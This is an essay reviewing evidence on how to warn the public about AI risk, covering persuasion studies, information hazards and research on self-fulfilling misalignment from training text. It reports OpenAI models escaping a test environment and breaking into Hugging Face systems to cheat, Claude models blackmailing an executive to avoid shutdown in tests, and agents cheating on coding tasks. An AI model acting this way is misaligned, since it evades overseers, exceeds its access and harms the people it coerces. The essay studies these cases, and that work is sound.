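Trippenbach and colleagues argue against scenarios on the psychological grounds that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their lives. They think *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. They did not test whether these mechanisms operate in the case of AI, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that they do.

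They also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, showed an invented nuclear war, and they credit it with changing both opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities. If that is right, an invented catastrophe can persuade people who already know of a similar real event, but there was no such event for AI takeover in 2025.

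### A real incident in place of a warning

A candidate came in July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them cheat.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message testing by Engagious, a research firm. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple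 account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

This result, from a documented incident, is the most encouraging so far for advocates who want to be specific, but it is weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and the firm's summary does not give the number of participants. No control group heard the new script without the incident. The script also changed in other ways. It now admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with one that AI is dehumanizing. The admission may have mattered, because participants in the second round began naming films and *Star Trek* episodes. Being reminded of science fiction apparently did not stop them from taking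 the danger seriously, though the ethics scholars' criticism might suggest it would.

Participants supported the six policies that Engagious proposed, including a "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This finding from July makes the choice between specific and vague warnings look less urgent.

Appeals to authority also did badly in a small poll by AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI experts. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how the group asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. A reader suggested that people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, because the argument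 gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the average participant had started at 24%.

### What an argument, a talk or a packet of articles can do

The arguments in that poll were abstract in the sense used here. One of them, as it appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, mentions no company or weapon. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems very competent, so the systems' goals will determine the future.

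Abstract arguments for AI risk had very little effect in a study by AI Impacts. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, each argument had counterarguments listed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. An abstract argument that persuades slightly on its own may therefore hurt the advocate's case in a debate, although this earlier round had only 40 participants.

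The arguments that raised estimates the most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, while arguments about hostile new agents ranked lower. This gives some support to the multipolar stories that Christiano and Critch told, but the differences come from what AI Impacts itself calls a "small and scrappy poll".

Longer material seems to change views more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies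 went ahead largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

People who attend an evening talk with that title are hardly typical, and 93% of this audience already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study also had no comparison group, Soares co-wrote it, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

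For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated control essay. Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of that increase remained a month later. The four essays differed a lot in style. Some commenters called one of them boring and academic, while others enjoyed Alexander's own question-and-answer format. But he found no significant difference in how much the four essays raised concern. His readers were unusual, since 60% already knew the debate fairly well, but the result still casts doubt on the view that presentation matters enormously.

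A text can also persuade people of something other than its main point. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found little sign that describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check whether reading could change anyone's mind in one sitting, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. The 97 people in this group had a worse view of AI's effect on society after reading it. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not.

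The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, but the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. So the packet made people dislike AI more without clearly convincing them of the danger that most concerns people who warn about takeover. The results on safety testing and loss of control call for some caution, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on these topics before and after the reading, and a shift in answers caused by the different questions would look like a change of mind. The question about society was the same both times.

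### A detailed scenario against an abstract argument

None of these studies gave one group a detailed takeover scenario and another group an abstract argument for the same risk, of similar length and tone, and then measured what each group believed. Advocates would probably want this comparison most, but a search of research preprints found no such experiment.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing specific warnings against vague ones. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was a summary of the case for worry by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The others were an older warning about several technologies and a neutral news article. But the Aschenbrenner and Russell passages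 differ in subject, style and their writers' reputations, as well as in how specific they are. With about 28 readers per passage, the study could also detect only large differences.

Studies that present the same danger in different ways offer some indirect evidence. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours thesis for which Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Each story had one version with an individual victim and another with statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the one with a victim raised it more. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was the only one not taken from the news. An invented future can therefore move people when it has a specific victim,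 at least if the harm comes from a person misusing AI. It is harder to say whether the same is true of AI takeover, where everyone is a victim.

Frightening people has a cost in credibility. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, reports an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture, or nothing on the subject. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. The share who called the existential risk extremely high was 9%, against 2% in the control group. But readers found that article less credible, and this held its effect back. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. (She warns that it was her first such study and that she tested too many things at once.)

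The best evidence on the effects of detail comes from outside AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some possible future. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening, and suggests continuations as the person types. They ran two experiments, one with 1,007 people about cuts to science funding and one with 894 people about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants used the system to write about the risk, some read a standard story about it by experts, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

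Earlier research on narrative persuasion suggests that a story can make an imagined event feel like a real experience and leave readers less inclined to argue back. Here the personalised stories made the risk feel closer than the standard story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, a small-to-moderate effect. Their effect on policy attitudes, also relative to the standard story, varied far more between the two topics, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

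Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the science-funding experiment, the effect on attitudes appeared only among people who knew little about the subject. That fits the Harvard survey, where newcomers changed their views most. AI is constantly in the news, so opinions about it may already be hardening, but most of Engagious's participants had never heard of an incident that experts were calling a warning shot.

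Participants' comments partly support the objection that specific stories sound implausible. Every personalised story about science funding included a 14-month wait to see a specialist. The wait was the second most common theme both when people explained what had worked and when they explained what hadn't. It helped some of them picture the consequences and gave others something definite to reject. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved most in that experiment. A detail that puts off some listeners can still be worth including if it persuades more of the others, and an advocate can't tell whether it does from the complaints alone.

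A vivid story can also obscure its policy message. About 13% of the complaints in the science-funding experiment came from people who became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a public question. For the satellite story, 17% of complaints were that it did not explain how an attack would cause the disruption or how better security could prevent it. Dubber and Lazar's criticism of abstract arguments can evidently apply to detailed stories too.

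## Whether published scenarios give ideas to people or to AI systems

Some readers of the satellite story complained that it never explained how the attack would work. A writer may have a good reason to leave that out, because a reader could use the explanation to carry out an attack. AI systems also learn from text on the internet, so a story about a treacherous AI might help make a real system treacherous.

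### What a takeover story gives away

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An invented AI takeover may still contain true ideas. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger comes from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough. For example, a well-prepared physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details.

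An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work, and a warning that singles out the most dangerous one shortens that search.

Takeover stories mostly spread ideas and attract attention, and few of them contain usable details. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story depends on machines that nobody knows how to build, which was the chemists' complaint. Sable's pandemic draws attention to engineered disease, but that was hardly a new idea. The gradual stories by Christiano and Critch contain nothing that a malicious person could carry out, since the disaster comes from the actions of thousands of companies that mean no harm.

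Dubber and Lazar's warning about military cyber agents comes closer to giving attackers usable ideas, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bostrom made the general point that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. So the specifics that make this warning more useful to a power company than an abstract argument also make it more useful to an attacker.

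### Whether people act on them

A LessWrong user planning research on which AI capabilities could lead to a takeover asked how to write about the subject without giving ideas to malicious or careless people. One person replied that this can't be done, for AI or for many other technologies, and that the closest thing to a solution is to show the work only to people one has vetted. In another discussion, someone answered the same worry by saying that governments and AI companies had surely thought of most such scenarios already, and that 99.9999999% of the audience would have no power to carry them out.

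Taken literally, that figure leaves about eight people on Earth, which is little reassurance if even one of them is interested. The point about publicity is stronger. SecurityWeek's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article, shows that such ideas now appear in mainstream news. Bostrom warned that repeating a public idea can still do harm by making it more prominent, but the hundredth retelling of a famous plot surely adds less to its prominence than the first.

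The best-known example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, wrote to a colleague about biological weapons. He said the group had not noticed such weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them", by worrying again and again about how easily someone could make them from common materials (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009, *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*). Pita and Gunaratna think he may have meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population.

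There are reasons to doubt al-Zawahiri's account. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Qaeda also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, so the general idea can't have been new to its leaders.

The group also made little progress after turning its attention to biological weapons. Its programme started with $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The second had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. Aum Shinrikyo was much richer, but it acquired only a harmless anthrax strain used to make vaccines.

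This history supports the reply that few people can act on a frightening idea, although AI could change that by supplying some of the skill they lack. By his own account, al-Zawahiri was struck by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. An advocate who says that AI will soon let almost anyone build a weapon is making a similar claim, which may be riskier to repeat than an elaborate plot.

A short search of news and policy sources found no documented case of anyone trying to carry out a published AI scenario. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of these scenarios depend on AI systems more powerful than any the public can use.

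Warnings may also have led to violence by making people afraid. Authorities allege that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to court documents described by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record of anti-AI violence so far and the risk that such fears will motivate terrorism. Keeping warnings vague would not prevent this, because someone can believe that extinction is near without having a particular idea of how it would happen.

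### Whether AI systems learn from them

Bostrom also lists a template hazard, in which people copy a bad role model, sometimes without noticing. Researchers now have a similar worry about AI. In pretraining, an AI model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, its developer trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as answering helpfully, refusing dangerous requests and solving problems.

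Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI models behave badly partly because they were trained on text that describes AIs behaving badly. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, argued for taking it seriously in 2025. A model that has learned to predict essays about AIs with bad goals might act like one of those AIs when told that it is an AI. Turner wanted developers to test this and change their training if necessary. He didn't want pessimists to stop writing, and doubted that their silence would noticeably change such a large body of training text.

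A commenter on Turner's essay argued that silence would have been the right policy only if leaving dangerous AIs out of human writing were enough to make it safe to train on. Human writing has included dangerous AIs for decades, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so silence can no longer keep them out.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled study of the hypothesis. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is far smaller than leading models. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus many machine-written articles and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these articles and stories misbehaved in one version's training text and behaved well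 in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas, each with a good and a bad option. The dilemmas came in two sets, and the added text covered situations like those in only one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

| Training text | Questions the added text covered | Other questions |
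|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about misbehaving AI raised the rate by six points, and only on questions about situations the text covered. Text about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the other questions. Filtering also helped, but it removed most writing about AI of any kind, so we can't attribute that difference to frightening scenarios alone.

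After post-training, the model that had learned from extra text about misbehaving AI chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later. However, when they added such text only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in bad choices lasted. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. All these figures come from a small model answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a capable model would do with real tools.

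In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the effect in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about misbehaving AI, a second on the same number about well-behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning post-training, mostly on mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

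A small gap in the expected direction remained on the multiple-choice questions but tended to disappear on more realistic tests. When the models worked as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that either kind of text might make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct faster. The researchers said they may have used too little text or added it too late.

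### Claude's blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of its models' blackmail attempts in tests was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). In those tests, which Anthropic described in 2025, models acting as a fictional company's email assistant discovered that they were about to be shut down, and some blackmailed an executive to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's claim, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Maybe me too*).

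Anthropic's researchers were more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), writing that the model "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction. That would make fiction at least as responsible as warnings from advocates such as Yudkowsky. They had some indirect evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had left the character its safety training had taught it. That training had also consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model act on its own with tools.

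This evidence doesn't establish that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. To test that, Anthropic would have to train a model without them and see whether the blackmail stopped. The researchers instead added stories in which AI behaves well and measured the effect. Although these stories were not about blackmail, adding them alone significantly reduced misconduct in the tests. A larger set, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

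In further experiments, the benefit of training on the documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results. Differences between the experiments might explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and the reasons behind it, and the later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used more generic documents and rewarded correct answers.

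Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test, but in a later study Anthropic found worrying behaviour in other simulated settings.

### The AI 2027 authors' reply

Some readers told the *AI 2027* team that publishing its scenario might cause the misalignment it warned about. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the 2026 experiments, answered that one more story would make very little difference, because thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist, along with millions about good and bad people.

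The results from Tice and colleagues strongly support the view that a single writer has very little influence on AI systems. Their extra text about misbehaving AI came to roughly 5.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text). At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is equivalent to about 40,000 books of 100,000 words each, and it moved the answers by six points on the questions most closely related to it. The 14-point gain from filtering suggests that everything people have written about AI, taken together, has more influence.

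The team also argued that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining, and that its share of the influence would grow as companies used more computing power on it. They pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks made it cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. OpenAI's results fit this argument, but the lasting effects that Tice and colleagues found fit it less well. A reader objected that an AI may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation its later training didn't cover. Anthropic's account of the blackmail supports this objection, which matters because a takeover would presumably begin in such a situation.

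The team said that if the danger turned out to be real, developers could filter their data or tell models to disregard such stories, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI risk. Filtering worked for Tice and colleagues, but adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, so they relied on the same situations that make a takeover story frightening. The team had guessed that good examples might help when it wrote that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news, because a million stories about well-behaved AI might then produce a well-behaved AI.

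They admitted one exception, which was that a real AI might identify with the AI in their story rather than with the Terminator if *AI 2027* proved eerily accurate. They thought this unlikely, but the scenario's later record on the pace of research makes it a little harder to dismiss.

### What a writer can do

The simplest precaution is to leave out technical method. A story can include a pandemic without naming a pathogen or explaining how anyone made it. Most readers lose nothing by this, and titotal's criticism of "diamondoid bacteria" suggests that it can even help. But specialists can't check a missing step, and officials may not learn what they need to protect. A writer can give those people the details privately, but then the warning reaches fewer people. Others may also notice the secrecy, and Bostrom points out that an enemy who sees an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that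 it is valuable.

Advocates can also avoid stressing how easy an attack would be. This makes the warning somewhat less urgent, and they can't honestly leave out how easy the attack is if that is the reason for the warning.

To keep a story out of training data, a writer can post instructions telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away, or include a unique string of characters that lets developers find the story and remove it. Both methods depend on the developers' cooperation, and neither covers the reviews, quotations and news reports that a successful scenario attracts. Blocking crawlers may also keep the story out of AI assistants' answers, so that fewer people read it. Keeping scenarios out of training data also makes safety work harder. Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as one of the sources for their test questions, and an AI that helps people control other AIs will need to know how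 things could go wrong.

An expert told the *AI 2027* team that the danger may be greater when a text describes a specific real model, because a later model might take the description to be about itself. Scenario writers can easily avoid this problem by inventing a name for the AI, such as OpenBrain's Agent-4 or Galvanic's Sable. People reporting a documented incident have to use the model's real name, because nobody could check what happened without it.

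A writer can also add a version in which the AI is tempted and refuses. The *AI 2027* team said it was working on a branch where the AIs are especially well aligned and everything goes well. Adding such a version has the most experimental support of any change to a story's content, though one story of this kind, like one frightening story, is a tiny share of an AI's training data. It may also make the warning less alarming, since readers can choose the ending they prefer.
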